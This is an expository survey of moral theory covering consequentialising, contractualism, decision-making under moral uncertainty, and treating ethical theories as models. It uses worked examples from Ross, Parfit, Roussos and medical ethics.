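The condition about a single ranking is harder to define away. In a case that Joe Horton described in 2017, a building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can save one or both of them, but would lose both arms in either rescue. Most people think that he may walk on, given what he would lose, and that he may save both, but that it would be wrong to save only one. Yet if only one child had been there, he would have been permitted to save her or walk on. Saving one child ranks level with walking on when those are the only options, but below it when he could also save both. No single ranking with a rule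 of picking the best option can produce this pattern.

Portmore's two rankings produce this result, though a theory with two rankings no longer simply maximises the good. Another reply, reasonable in this case, is that saving one child when you could have saved both is a different outcome from saving the only child there. But someone who describes outcomes so finely that no outcome appears in two different choices can fit any verdicts, however inconsistent they seem, and the project then proves nothing.

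### Contractualism is just as flexible

Suikkanen accepts for the sake of argument that consequentialism can match any plausible view, but he thinks contractualism can do the same. In the theory's general form, contractualists compare the moral codes that everyone could adopt, rank them by some normative standard, and judge acts by the code that ranks highest.

Scanlon ranks codes by the objections that individuals have to living under them, and the best code is the one to which people have the weakest objections. The objections have to rest on burdens that anyone might care about, such as bodily harm, being unable to rely on other people's assurances, or having no control over one's own body. Among other contractualists, Parfit asked which code everyone has sufficient reason to want everyone to accept, and David Gauthier asked which one self-interested bargainers would choose.

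Consequentialists can reach new verdicts by changing their view of what is good, and contractualists can do so by changing their view of what counts as an objection. If someone believes that it is wrong to type a thank-you note instead of writing it by hand, a contractualist can say that receiving a typed note is so great a burden that people may reject any code that allows it. This deliberately silly example shows how little prevents contractualists from reaching whatever verdict they want.

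Ann can object to a code that requires her to kill, because having to kill an innocent person is a terrible burden. If her objection is stronger than the objections of Ben's five victims, the code forbids her to save them. People can object to having no freedom to choose among permissible options, so the nurse gets her day off. Sophie's children can object to every code that permits any of her options, because such a code fails to respect their dignity.

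Contractualists have usually presented their theory as an alternative to utilitarianism, so utilitarianism is the hardest view for them to match. Suikkanen suggests two ways to match it. Contractualists could let people add their objections together, as Parfit did with the thousand patients, and count only objections about happiness. Or they could suppose people choose a code without knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. John Harsanyi, an economist, argued that each person would then want the code with the highest expected well-being, which is the utilitarian choice.

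Suikkanen thinks Kantian ethics and virtue ethics may be equally flexible, because philosophers can interpret a contradiction in the will, or human flourishing, in many ways, but he leaves the question open. In *Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism and Scanlon's Contractualism*, he distinguishes the deep structural differences between two ethical frameworks from the more superficial differences between particular versions of them.

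If he is right, a large part of modern moral philosophy has been pointless. Philosophers typically argue against a theory by describing a case in which it gives the wrong verdict, and its defenders try to explain the verdict away. But on his view, some version of consequentialism gives the right verdicts, whatever they are, and so does some version of contractualism. Ross's example of the 1,001 units counts only against versions of consequentialism that give promises no weight of their own.

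This helps utilitarians less than it might seem, because utilitarianism is one version of consequentialism, with a fixed ranking and a fixed rule, and the counterexamples still apply to it. Someone who identifies ethics with consequentialism in general is safer but claims very little, since a Kantian can do the same after a few adjustments.

### Theories as methods

Suikkanen proposes that consequentialism and contractualism are methods of moral inquiry. He concludes that they are not criteria of rightness, because a framework without its details filled in doesn't yet specify which acts are right. He had previously rejected the view that they are methods, for the usual reason that constant calculation backfires, and also because students who apply theories to hard questions get awkward results, while good applied ethicists rarely apply them. Sidgwick had evaluated theories as methods, but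 Suikkanen thought he had mistakenly drawn conclusions about which acts are right from how people find this out.

His new proposal depends on how sure we are of the answer. At one extreme, we are certain, and nobody needs a method to tell whether it is wrong to torture babies for fun. Our considered judgements in such cases are fixed points, and we use them to choose among versions of the theories. Most people are sure, for example, that a surgeon may not kill a healthy orphan and use his organs to save five patients. Any acceptable consequentialist version must therefore distinguish doing harm from allowing it, or rank outcomes from the surgeon's point of view. Any acceptable contractualist version must let the orphan object to *how* he would die, since the five patients would also die without his organs. Working this out does not make us surer that the surgeon would be wrong, but it clarifies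 what our conviction involves.

At the other extreme, we have no answer to some questions. Some of these arise from new technologies in medicine or from artificial intelligence. Others arise when cases differ by small steps. Many people think it is wrong to kill one person to save two but permissible to kill one to save a billion, and for some numbers in between they can't tell whether it is permissible. For such questions, Suikkanen recommends formulating a version of a theory for each possible answer, then asking which version rests on a view of value, or of reasonable objections, that is appealing in its own right. If a view's only merit is that it produces a particular answer, as with the typed thank-you notes, that is a reason to distrust the answer.

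Most questions lie between these extremes, and for them he takes from Rawls's reflective equilibrium the idea of working from both ends. We usually choose the theory that fits our judgement, but sometimes we find that the judgement fits only a very strange view of value, and we change our minds.

He thinks students do badly because they apply the simplest version of a theory instead of comparing several, while applied ethicists do well because they already consider harms, benefits and people's objections without naming a theory. He suggests that even Thomson's violinist argument could count as an inquiry into which burdens justify rejecting a principle about abortion. This is possible, but it makes his claim hard to test, since almost any sensible discussion considers what would happen and who would object. He concedes that nobody has really tried the methods in their explicit form.

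### Climate policy and promises

Suikkanen thinks there is no true framework to find, so people should choose whichever works best for the problem, an attitude he calls pragmatic pluralism. He doesn't think anyone can tell in advance which framework that will be. A framework works if it helps people make modest progress, such as a clearer question, useful distinctions, or a better idea of which considerations matter, even if they don't all reach the same answer.

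Suikkanen uses climate policy as an example of a problem that suits consequentialism. The policies affect billions of people and whole ecosystems, and their effects are uncertain. Economists and philosophers who recommend different policies tend to disagree about identifiable points, such as how to treat risk, whether biodiversity matters apart from human well-being, and how much to discount future benefits. Damage worth $1 million a century from now counts as about $370,000 today at a discount rate of 1% a year, but about $7,600 at 5%. Once people see how much the rate matters, they can argue about it. Suikkanen doubts that contractualists could handle so many effects on so many people, although he has written a contractualist discussion of climate change.

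He finds contractualism more useful for hard questions about promises. Suppose the driver's friend asks for a lift to the interview, and the driver says, "I should be free on Tuesday." The friend makes no other arrangements, and it is unclear whether the driver has promised anything. Only two people are involved, the effects on each are simple and brief, and there is little uncertainty. It helps to ask what the friend could object to if the driver did not come, and what the driver could object to if such a remark were binding. Calculating total value would make the question more complicated without making it clearer.

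Both examples are plausible as reports of what philosophers have found useful, but they don't show that the choice of method is harmless. Suikkanen stresses that whatever consequentialists conclude about the climate, some version of contractualism will agree with it, but contractualists wouldn't necessarily arrive at that version. Suppose that a policy slightly improves life for billions of people and floods the homes of a small island nation. Someone who starts by adding up benefits will probably think first of the billions, while someone who starts with individual objections will think first of the islanders. The two could well recommend different policies, and "use whatever works" doesn't help them decide which of them has made progress. Dewey, who also treated theories as instruments, had the same difficulty.

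### Same verdicts, different explanations

The main objection is that moral theories are supposed to explain verdicts as well as give them. Two theories could give the same verdict on every possible act but conflicting explanations of why the wrong acts are wrong, in which case at most one theory would be correct. Portmore raised this objection in 2009, and Suikkanen follows Dreier in distinguishing two forms of it.

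People can disagree about ordinary moral explanations. Two people may agree that breaking promises is wrong, but one thinks it shows disrespect for the person promised, and the other thinks it disappoints expectations the promiser deliberately created. This is a real disagreement, but Suikkanen points out that it does not divide the ethical frameworks. A consequentialist can treat either the disrespect or the disappointment as what makes the outcome bad, and a contractualist can treat either as grounds for a strong objection.

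The more difficult form concerns the frameworks themselves. Perhaps consequentialists hold that acts are right only because they have the best consequences, and contractualists hold that acts are right only because a code that nobody could reasonably reject permits them. These claims conflict. Suikkanen answers that both are too implausible to take seriously, using an argument from Thomson. She wrote that she could not bring herself to believe that torturing babies to death for fun is wrong because a system of rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Suikkanen says the same of the claim that torture is wrong because it fails to maximise the good. He thinks it is wrong because it hurts the baby, or because she loses the life she would have had.

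Some versions of each framework recognise these simple reasons. If a consequentialist and a contractualist agree about which acts are wrong and which concrete features make them wrong, Dreier thinks they may differ only in notation.

Thomson's example makes this look easier than it is. The fact that an act hurts a baby can't fully explain why it is wrong, because vaccinations hurt babies too. It is fair to ask why pain makes torture wrong but not vaccination. A utilitarian will say that vaccination prevents far more suffering than it causes, and a contractualist will say that nobody speaking for the baby could reasonably object to it. Both answers are compatible with the thought that torture is wrong because it hurts, but they are rival accounts of when and why hurting someone matters.

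Parfit took a view of this kind. He claimed that the Triple Theory identifies a higher-level feature of wrong acts that unites the others, not that it identifies the most important one. Scanlon came to a similar view. In a passage that Parfit quotes, Scanlon writes that he should not have described contractualism as an account of the property of wrongness, and that an act's harmfulness may make it reasonable to reject a principle permitting it. But making the claim more modest makes it less clear what the theory explains. McNaughton and Rawling take theories like these to hold that being forbidden by the principle is what makes an act wrong, not merely a test of whether it is wrong.

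The point also causes trouble for convergence. Baumann (2021) presents Parfit with a dilemma over whether the Triple Theory is three theories with the same verdicts or one combined theory. If it is three, each explains the verdicts differently, and the disagreement that worried Parfit has moved from which acts are wrong to why they are wrong. If it is one, its defenders must say whether good results, universal willingness or the lack of reasonable objections explains the verdicts, or how all three explain them together.

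Physicists can likewise describe the motion of a pendulum by the forces on it or by its energy. The two methods give the same answers, physicists use whichever makes the problem easier, and few of them worry about which is true. If moral theories are like that, Suikkanen is right, but Ann's case suggests that they aren't always. The table ranks the outcome in which she kills below the one in which Ben does, and the only evident reason for this is the prior belief that she may not kill, so the ranking can't explain the belief. Suikkanen accepts this, since he says that in clear cases our convictions support the theories and not the other way round.

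He allows that theories may still disagree about what ultimately makes pain or a promise count, but he assigns that dispute to metaethics and finds it hard to see what could settle it. That seems too quick, because theories differ in how much they explain. A utilitarian ranks outcomes by happiness before considering any verdict about promises or killing, so the theory could explain those verdicts if they were correct, and Ross could argue against it with a single example. A consequentialist who adjusts the ranking to fit each conviction avoids such examples, but then has no independent explanation of why Ann may not kill.

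## 2000 to 2026: theories as hypotheses and theories as models

Suikkanen wants people to use whichever framework helps them, because he doesn't think any of them is true. Many philosophers do think that one theory is true, but they can't tell which, and they have to act before they find out. Since about 2000, some of them have treated theories as rival hypotheses that a person can be more or less confident in. Others compare theories to scientific models, which leave things out on purpose and can be useful without being true.

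### Acting before we know which theory is true

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord ask how people should act when they are uncertain about morality itself. In their example, Alice could spend £20 on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets, which would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts but not how much she owes to distant strangers, so she doesn't know whether she may have the meal.

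From the sixteenth century onwards, Catholic theologians argued over a similar question, what to do when Church authorities disagreed on moral matters. Pascal attacked the casuists partly for holding that a person may follow any respectable opinion, even when the opposite opinion has better support. Secular philosophers mostly neglected the problem until Ted Lockhart published *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* in 2000. Twenty years later, MacAskill and his colleagues knew of only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles on it.

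The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, Jill, which counts against the obvious rule of doing whatever is most likely to be right. Jill's patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it and the other will kill him, and she can't tell which is which. Jill should obviously prescribe A, even though A is certain not to be the best treatment and B has an even chance of being the best.

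She has to consider how much is at stake as well as how likely each result is. Suppose a cure is worth +100, relief +90 and death −100. B and C then each have an expected value of (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0, while A's is 90.

*Moral Uncertainty* defends a similar rule for uncertainty about theories, at least as the default. Each theory gives an act a degree of "choiceworthiness", which measures how strong the reasons for the act are if that theory is true. The expected choiceworthiness of an act A is

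EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

where C(T₁) is the person's confidence in the first theory, from 0 to 1, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. The person should choose the act with the highest total.

Take Ross's case, in which breaking a promise produces one more unit of good than keeping it. Someone is 0.7 confident in utilitarianism and 0.3 confident in Ross's view. Give keeping the promise a score of 0 on both. Breaking it scores +1 on utilitarianism, for the extra unit, and let us say −5 on Ross's view. Its expected choiceworthiness is

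(0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × −5) = 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8.

This is below 0, so the person should keep the promise even though they think utilitarianism is probably true. With these scores, anyone whose confidence in Ross's view is greater than one in six should keep the promise.

A person who reasons like this believes that at most one of the theories is correct, but doesn't decide what to do by applying the theory they think most likely. MacAskill and his colleagues call the chosen act "appropriate" rather than right, meaning that a rational and conscientious person with those beliefs would prefer it. If utilitarianism is true, the person who keeps the promise acts appropriately but wrongly.

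Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, doubt that this second assessment has any place in morality. If a man sincerely believes a cruel theory, acting on it does not make his cruelty any better. Like Stocker, Weatherson also objects that a good person keeps a promise to a friend out of concern for the friend, not out of a general wish to avoid wrongdoing. These are good reasons not to treat appropriateness as an excuse. But Alice is asking what to do with her £20, and telling her to do whatever is in fact right does not help her.

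### Comparing the scales of different theories

The weak point in the calculation is the −5, a number Ross never gave. If we divide every score on his view by five, his ranking of the acts and the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same, but the advice changes.

| | Utilitarianism (confidence 0.7) | Ross's view (confidence 0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness of breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
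| First scale for Ross | +1 | −5 | −0.8 |
| Ross's scale divided by five | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

On the second scale, the person should break the promise. The advice changes when the wrong of breaking it, on Ross's view, is two and a third times as large as the gain on utilitarianism, and neither theory provides a way to measure that ratio.

*Moral Uncertainty* explains the difficulty using measurement theory. If a theory has an interval scale, we can compare the sizes of gaps in choiceworthiness within it. We can also add a constant to all its scores, or multiply them all by a positive number, and still have the same theory. Adding a constant doesn't affect the formula's comparison of options, because it raises every option equally, but multiplying can change the result, as the table shows. The formula therefore works only if the theories are "unit-comparable", meaning that we can compare a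 gap on one theory with a gap on another. Celsius and Fahrenheit are also interval scales, but both measure temperature, so we can mark them side by side on one thermometer, whereas we have no such instrument for comparing Ross's theory with Bentham's.

For this pair there may be a solution, since Ross also believed in a duty to produce good. We could assume that an extra unit of good counts as much for him as for a utilitarian, and that he adds other duties on top. Breaking the promise then scores +1 for the extra unit and −6 for the breach, for a total of −5, and we can no longer divide by five. But we could instead assume that morality matters no more in total on Ross's view than on a utilitarian's, and that he spreads the same concern over more duties. A unit of good then counts for less on his view. It is unclear how to choose between these assumptions. With a Kantian who refuses to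 add up benefits at all, there may be no shared unit to start from.

Lockhart's solution was to give the best available act in every decision the same score on each theory, and to do likewise for the worst. In Ross's case this produces the second row of the table. When there are two theories and two options, the rule always amounts to following the theory one believes more. It also discards information about the strength of preferences, so a utilitarian's tiny preference for the extra unit counts for as much as a strong objection to breaking one's word.

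Other theories do not provide even an interval scale. They only rank the options, without indicating how far apart they are, so there are no values to multiply by the person's confidence. MacAskill has proposed treating such theories as voters, with each vote weighted by the person's confidence in the theory. Suppose Ann, who can stop Ben from killing five people only by killing a bystander, could also shout a warning that would let two of the five escape. She is 0.6 confident in utilitarianism, which ranks killing the bystander first, shouting second and doing nothing last. She is 0.4 confident in a theory that ranks shouting first, doing nothing second and killing last. Under each theory, an option gains a point for every option ranked below it and loses a point for every option ranked above it.

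- Killing the bystander scores (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × −2) = 0.4.
- Shouting scores (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 2) = 0.8.
- Doing nothing scores (0.6 × −2) + (0.4 × 0) = −1.2.

So Ann should shout. This seems a sensible compromise, and she reached it without comparing the theories' scales.

The simplest way to avoid the comparison is to follow the theory one has most confidence in. However, Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this rule can lead someone into a series of choices with a worse expected result than the alternative, according to every theory they take seriously.

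For example, suppose a woman is evenly split between two theories, and a book she will read tonight will tip her towards one of them, with an even chance of either. Tomorrow she can do one of two acts, or neither. The first act scores +1 on the first theory and −10 on the second, the second act scores −10 on the first theory and +1 on the second, and doing neither scores 0 on both. If she plans to follow whichever theory she favours after reading the book, her plan, judged before she reads it, has an expected value of (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −10) = −4.5 on either theory, which is worse than doing neither.

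Gustafsson finds that the voting rule and other methods that avoid comparing scales have the same problem. This is a strong argument that people have to compare theories somehow, but it doesn't provide a method for doing so.

Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, traces the problem to how people assign the scores. The driver should ask, "How much do I want to keep the promise, supposing that Ross is right?" rather than how much value Ross's theory gives to keeping it. The answers for different theories then all measure one person's desires, so they share a scale.

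This proposal also helps with theories that outweigh the rest even when we have little confidence in them. If a strict theory counts lying as a thousand times worse than an ordinary harm, then confidence of 0.01 in that theory contributes 0.01 × −1,000 = −10, enough to overrule almost everything else. A person who would not care a thousand times as much, even if the strict theory were true, need not accept that figure. But the advice now depends on how much people happen to care. Someone who would hardly mind breaking a promise even if Ross were right would be permitted to break it, and Ross would say that this person most needs correcting.

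### Where particularism fits

The formula requires a number for each act under each theory. Particularists deny that there is any general way to get from the features of an act to its moral status. If the driver is 0.2 confident that Dancy is right, particularism does not supply a number to multiply by 0.2, because on its own it implies neither that breaking this promise is bad nor that it is harmless.

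The driver could split the 0.2 further, perhaps giving 0.15 to the view that no principles are true and this promise matters a great deal, and 0.05 to the view that no principles are true and this promise happens not to matter. *Moral Uncertainty* allows for something like this, since the items on its list can be single moral considerations as well as complete theories. The arithmetic then works. But the driver can fill in the numbers only by examining this promise closely and judging how much it matters, which is what a particularist already recommended. The formula adds a way to combine that judgement with the verdicts of theories, and a particularist has no reason to accept that judgement should work this way.

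Dewey's view causes a different problem. If the good, the right and the virtuous have no common denominator, some options will be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to others. The book calls such an incomplete ranking a "preorder" and notes that no set of numbers can represent it. So treating theories as hypotheses is least awkward for theories that, like utilitarianism, give everything a precise score, and gets harder the more a theory departs from that pattern. A person who reasons with the formula may therefore lean towards theories like utilitarianism without having argued for them.

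### Maps and languages

Someone who is 0.7 confident in utilitarianism treats it as a claim that is either true or false. The philosopher David Schmidtz has proposed that moral theories are more like maps, which represent their subject selectively for people who already have a question. A map can be accurate or misleading but is not exactly true or false, and one that is good for walkers may be useless to sailors. On his account, a theory that helps answer "What are my children due?" may not help answer "What are my employees due?" Fesmire's image of a flat map of a landscape with many dimensions makes much the same point.

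*How do moral theories stand to each other?* (2020) accepts part of the comparison between moral theories and maps but finds two faults in it. First, travellers choose their own destination when they use a map, whereas a moral theory sets the destination. If a stranger steps into a lift and asks, "Where do I have to go?", a helpful person asks where he is trying to get to. A utilitarian would give him both the destination (the most happiness) and the route without asking. Second, two maps of a mountain show the same mountain, but a Kantian and an Aristotelian disagree about what morality is, so their theories may not describe the same thing.

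The article prefers to compare theories to languages. A grammar determines what a speaker can easily express, and the basic concepts of a theory, such as duty or virtue, likewise shape what its supporters notice. Languages change as people need to talk about new things, and a moral theory suited to one period may have little to offer in another. Nobody expects a single language to express everything equally well. On this view, each theory has areas of life in which it is most useful:

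- virtue ethics in personal life, where people try to give their own lives some order;
- contractualism in small joint undertakings, such as a shared house, where everyone can take part in decisions;
- Kantian ethics in forming plans and carrying them out without contradicting oneself;
- consequentialism in public office, where somebody has a fixed goal and responsibility for many people who can't all take part.

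This is a useful guide to what each theory's founders had in mind, but it doesn't explain how the theories relate where their areas overlap. Suppose a minister has promised an old friend a public post, and another candidate would do the job slightly better. The case belongs both to personal life and to public office, and the two theories give opposite advice. French and German don't conflict in this way, and a person who speaks both never has to choose which is right. Rawls's comparison with grammar had a similar difficulty, because accurate grammars of two languages can't disagree.

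The article recognises the problem and suggests choosing the theory that keeps people free to reconsider, on the grounds that freedom limits itself, since some restrictions on freedom are necessary to protect it. This is a moral preference. A utilitarian would ask why freedom should settle the matter, and the preference doesn't obviously help the minister. The article also allows that what best helps people get along might be morally mistaken, a claim that requires some standard other than usefulness.

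### What modelling involves

Joe Roussos's *Modelling in Normative Ethics* (2022) replaces these analogies with a more detailed comparison. Roussos thinks much of what moral philosophers already do is modelling in the scientific sense.

An earlier paper on theories of rational belief, Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, explains the method with a pond of fish. The population grows from week to week, but crowding slows it as the pond fills up. Let N be the population as a fraction of the most that the pond can hold. The modeller writes

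Nₜ₊₁ = 4Nₜ(1 − Nₜ)

where t counts weeks. If the pond is a fifth full this week, the equation gives 0.64 for next week, about 0.92 for the week after, and about 0.29 for the week after that. The modeller then studies the equation in place of the pond. Philosophers of science call this indirect inquiry.

The equation is not strictly true of any pond. Modellers use the term "idealisation" for two kinds of deliberate departure from the truth. They may leave something out, as this model leaves out fishing and differences in size between fish. Or they may distort something, as when physicists imagine a frictionless surface or this modeller treats time as moving in jumps of a week.

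Idealisations can produce misleading results. If the pond is exactly half full, the equation gives a full pond next week and no fish the week after. A sensible modeller would not warn the owner, because this result comes from the simplifications and probably not from anything about the fish. Following the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, Roussos holds that a model needs a "key", like the key on a map, that shows which of its results apply to the world.

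Scientists also use several models of one thing. They treat water as a continuous fluid to explain waves, and as separate particles to explain how a drop of ink spreads. Water can't be both, but each model is good enough for its purpose, and people who have both understand water better than people who have one. Many philosophers of science therefore judge a model by whether it is adequate for its purpose rather than by whether it is true.

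Much of ethics has these features. A trolley problem specifies how many people will die and by whose action, but not who they are. The people in Rawls's original position do not know their own wealth or talents. Rawls justified this distortion on moral grounds, since he thought such knowledge should not affect the choice of principles. According to Copeland (2024), in *Ethics as Generative Modelling*, Roussos describes ethics as "an indirect strategy of inquiry" and holds that philosophers should evaluate a thought experiment's results relative to its purpose.

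We can also read act utilitarianism as a model. It distorts well-being by representing each person's as an exact number, and it omits who has promised what to whom. It might still be useful to a health ministry comparing vaccination programmes that differ by thousands of lives. In Ross's promise case, it implies that one should break one's word for a gain of one unit in a thousand. A modeller could treat this result as the fish modeller treats the empty pond, on the grounds that the options differ so little in well-being that what the model omits matters more.

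This reply lets people go on using utilitarian calculations after Ross's objection, but it gives up the claim that utilitarianism is the complete truth about right and wrong. It is also easy to abuse, because if a philosopher can dismiss every unwelcome verdict as a side effect, no case will ever count against the model. The key therefore has to be fixed in advance. The ministry would have to say beforehand that it uses the model only for large programmes, and then accept the model's verdicts on them, even unwelcome ones.

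Roussos acknowledged in the 2021 paper that modelling has drawbacks. Conclusions about what people ought to do become less direct, because some of a model's idealisations have nothing to do with what ought to be the case but may still influence the result. Models also apply only within limits, so anyone who hoped for universal and necessary truths has to accept something less ambitious.

### A middle ground between theory and anti-theory

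Roussos argues that both sides of the anti-theory debate overlook scientific models, and so he takes a position between the two. Philosophers who see themselves as modellers can agree with Baier that no system captures moral life and still build small systems to study parts of it.

This position does better than Fotion's "weak" theories against the complaint that theorists reduce many ethical ideas to a few. Williams objected to treating the ideas left out as probable prejudices, but a modeller who leaves out loyalty need not think it is a prejudice, just as the fish modeller does not think fishing is an illusion. However, Baier wanted philosophers to study moral practice with historians and novelists, which is different from building models of it. A modeller could use historians' findings but would still have to choose what to simplify.

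Particularists might accept models too. They could treat a principle like "promises count in favour of keeping them" as a deliberate simplification, and its failure in the case of the friend who lied about the interview would be no more surprising than the equation's failure to fit a pond. But somebody has to see that the principle fails in this case. McDowell would say that people judge such cases correctly through this ability to see what a situation calls for, and that a person who has it could manage without the model. A modeller can answer that people often lack the ability, or have it only for situations like the ones they grew up with.

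### Population ethics and priority for the worse off

Roussos applies the idea to population ethics, which deals with how good it is for different numbers of people to exist. Suppose ten billion people have excellent lives, at a well-being of 80 each, for a total of 800 billion. If 900 billion people have lives barely worth living, at 1 each, the total is 900 billion. Ranking populations by total well-being means preferring the second, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ranking by average well-being avoids this but has other strange results. For example, if everyone alive is in agony at −100, creating more people at −50 raises the average and so counts as an improvement.

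Philosophers such as Gustaf Arrhenius have explained these failures with impossibility theorems, which show that no ranking of populations can meet a short list of conditions that each seem hard to deny. A reader might conclude that our moral beliefs about populations, or even about ethics in general, are inconsistent.

Roussos argues that the modelling view changes how we should understand these theorems and their importance for the rest of ethics. A theorem is certain, but it is about the representation used to prove it. Those representations typically describe a life by its level of well-being and assume that a limited number of small steps connects any two levels. If that assumption is a simplification, the contradiction might come from it, as the empty pond came from counting in weeks. Some philosophers reject the small steps because they deny that any number of slightly pleasant lives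 could add up to an excellent one.

The theorems remain a serious problem for anyone who can't say which simplification is responsible. A government that sets climate policy will affect how many people live and how well, whether or not it has a satisfactory model. People who have never seen the numbers still find the conditions appealing. So the modelling view gives a reason to examine the assumptions before despairing of ethics, but it leaves most of that examination to be done.

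Roussos's other example from within ethics is prioritarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines it as the view that gives extra weight to gains and losses in well-being that affect people at lower levels. One way to do this is to add up the square roots of people's well-being. Raising someone from 25 to 36 then adds 6 − 5 = 1, while raising someone from 100 to 116 adds about 0.77. A utilitarian would prefer the second change because it increases well-being by 16 rather than 11.

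Critics have objected that prioritarianism goes wrong when only one person is involved. Suppose a patient can choose between a treatment that leaves her well-being at 49 for certain and one with an even chance of leaving it at 100 or 4. The risky treatment has the higher expected well-being, 52 against 49. But averaging the square roots of well-being gives (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6 for the risky treatment and 7 for the safe one. A doctor who followed this rule would choose the safe treatment, against the patient's own interests as she might reasonably see them, and no one else would benefit.

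*Parfitian Priority, Gene Therapy, and Disability* reports that Parfit answered an objection of this kind partly by appealing to other principles. He had once praised prioritarianism because someone could hold it as a complete moral view, but he also said that the earlier writers who held versions of it were all pluralists. A modeller can make the pluralist position more exact. The square roots represent fairness between people, so the model's key would exclude choices that concern only one person. The modeller would not need to show that the square root is the true function, since several similar curves could serve the same purpose. A critic may still suspect that the exclusion was added only to avoid the counterexample. The best answer is that the exclusion follows from the model's purpose, which anyone could have stated before hearing about the patient.

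### A plea for smaller models

Krister Bykvist, one of the three philosophers who wrote about maximising expected choiceworthiness, has since recommended models in *A plea for modelling in ethics*, written with Roussos (2025). Bykvist and Roussos describe models as "more local, and less ambitious, than theories". They think philosophers already build models without realising it, and would do it better if they learned from the philosophy of science. They do not ask anyone to give up other methods.

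Most interestingly, they suggest that a model can break a deadlock, because people with opposed principles can apply those principles to the same simplified case and see exactly where they disagree. Suppose a hospital has one machine. Patient A needs it for a whole month and would gain twenty years of life. Patients B and C could use it one after the other in that month and would gain twelve years each. A utilitarian would treat B and C, who would gain twenty-four years in total, while a contractualist who compares people one by one would treat A, who has the most to lose.

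Suppose that A would gain only ten years. Both of them would then treat B and C. They agree that years of life matter and on how to compare ten years with twelve. They disagree only when the option with the largest individual gain is not the one with the largest total gain, and the hospital can check how often that happens. If it is rare, the staff can agree on a policy for all other cases. When it does happen, the model makes clear that the use of the machine depends on whether to add together different people's gains, but it does not settle that question.

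The book on moral uncertainty can itself be read as modelling. Few people are exactly 0.7 confident in anything, and its three writers say that the exact values don't matter. It matters more whether the advice stays the same when the numbers change. In Ross's case, a different choice of scale changes the advice, so the calculation leaves the question open.

### The dispute in medical ethics

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published a debate about whether doctors and nurses naturally use several models at once, as they might seem to. It began with the 2021 article "Where the Ethical Action Is", in which Doug Hardman and Phil Hutchinson argued that medical and ethical thinking are two aspects of a situation rather than two kinds of thinking, and that medicine would gain more from studying actual situations in detail than from moral theory.

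In *Ethical theories as multiple models* (2023), Wagner used Roussos's work to reply that if theories are partial and simplified descriptions, clinicians don't have to decide which one is true. They can use several together, because each draws attention to a different aspect of the case, and Wagner calls these contributions "clearly complementary".

Hardman and Hutchinson (2023), in *Whose models?*, answered with two objections. The first borrows a story attributed to the sociologists Roy Turner and Aaron Cicourel. An archaeologist who has spent years painstakingly reconstructing an ancient city turns down a ride there in a time machine and goes back to digging. Hardman and Hutchinson argue that scholars of medical ethics who study models when they could study real clinics are in the same position, and call them "archaeologists by choice".

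For example, suppose a surgeon is considering whether to remove the prostate of a man with a slow-growing cancer. Using a consequentialist model, the surgeon would compare years of life with the risk of incontinence. Using a model based on autonomy, the surgeon would check whether the man understands the options. The surgeon then learns from him that his wife is dying and that he wants to be able to lift her for the next few months. This may decide the matter, but neither model includes it.

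But the story about the archaeologist proves less than it seems to. The ecologist uses the equation even while standing next to the pond, because looking at the fish doesn't reveal next month's population. A surgeon who attends closely to the man in the room may not think of the patient whose operation is postponed because of that man's. Models and close attention to a particular case are both incomplete, and they leave out different things.

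The second objection is harder to answer. Ecologists can simplify the pond because they agree about what matters for explaining a fish population, but in ethics what matters is itself in dispute. Whoever builds the model decides before the discussion starts that well-being counts and loyalty doesn't, or the reverse. A specialist in ethics has no more authority to do this than the surgeon or the patient. Hardman and Hutchinson conclude that the model begs the question.

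Using several models, as Wagner recommends, is a partial defence, because readers can see when one model leaves out loyalty and another includes it. The defence fails when all the available models leave out the same thing, as when, according to Stocker, theorists long neglected friendship. But describing a situation in detail also involves selection. Anscombe pointed out that any act has many true descriptions, and a doctor who reports a case to colleagues has to choose among them. People can challenge a model's omissions more easily than a narrator's if the modeller has listed them.

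### What a moral model represents

The fish equation models a pond, but it is less obvious what act utilitarianism would model. If it represents people's moral judgements, as Rawls's early description of moral theory suggests, then it belongs to psychology, and an accurate model of a prejudiced society's judgements would include its prejudices. If it represents the moral truth, then there is such a truth, and the question of what it is remains. It may instead represent ordinary things such as patients, machines and years of life, with the moral part lying in what people do with the representation. Roussos took roughly this view of rational belief in 2021, holding that a mathematical model represents a person's beliefs in a simplified form and that philosophers use it to say what the person ought to believe.

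This third answer seems the best because it doesn't require anyone to settle what moral facts are before building a model. But it moves the problem to the step from the model to the recommendation. The hospital's model represents the years that A, B and C would gain, but not whether the staff should choose the largest total. Somebody has to add a principle for choosing, and utilitarians and contractualists will add different ones.

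Perhaps a model need not represent anything. *Representation and Artefactualism* (Sartori 2026) discusses philosophers of science who object to the traditional view that a model stands for some part of the world, and who emphasise that models are things people make. Sartori looks for a way to combine the two approaches. If a moral model is mainly a tool, it could be useful even if there are no moral facts, a view that would have suited Dewey. We would then need to say what it means for the model to work well.

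An ecologist can check a model's prediction by counting the fish next week. A moral model meant to help people act rightly can't be checked in a similar way, because anyone who says that it succeeded must already have a view about which acts were right. If the test is our considered judgements, the model is in the same position as a theory in Rawls's reflective equilibrium, except that its user has stated its limits. Copeland considers a version of this objection, that a good process of modelling can't guarantee an ethical outcome. She replies that the objection assumes a definition of "ethical" agreed beforehand, and that people who already had one wouldn't need the process. For her, the purpose of building models together is to reach a shared understanding and discover new options.

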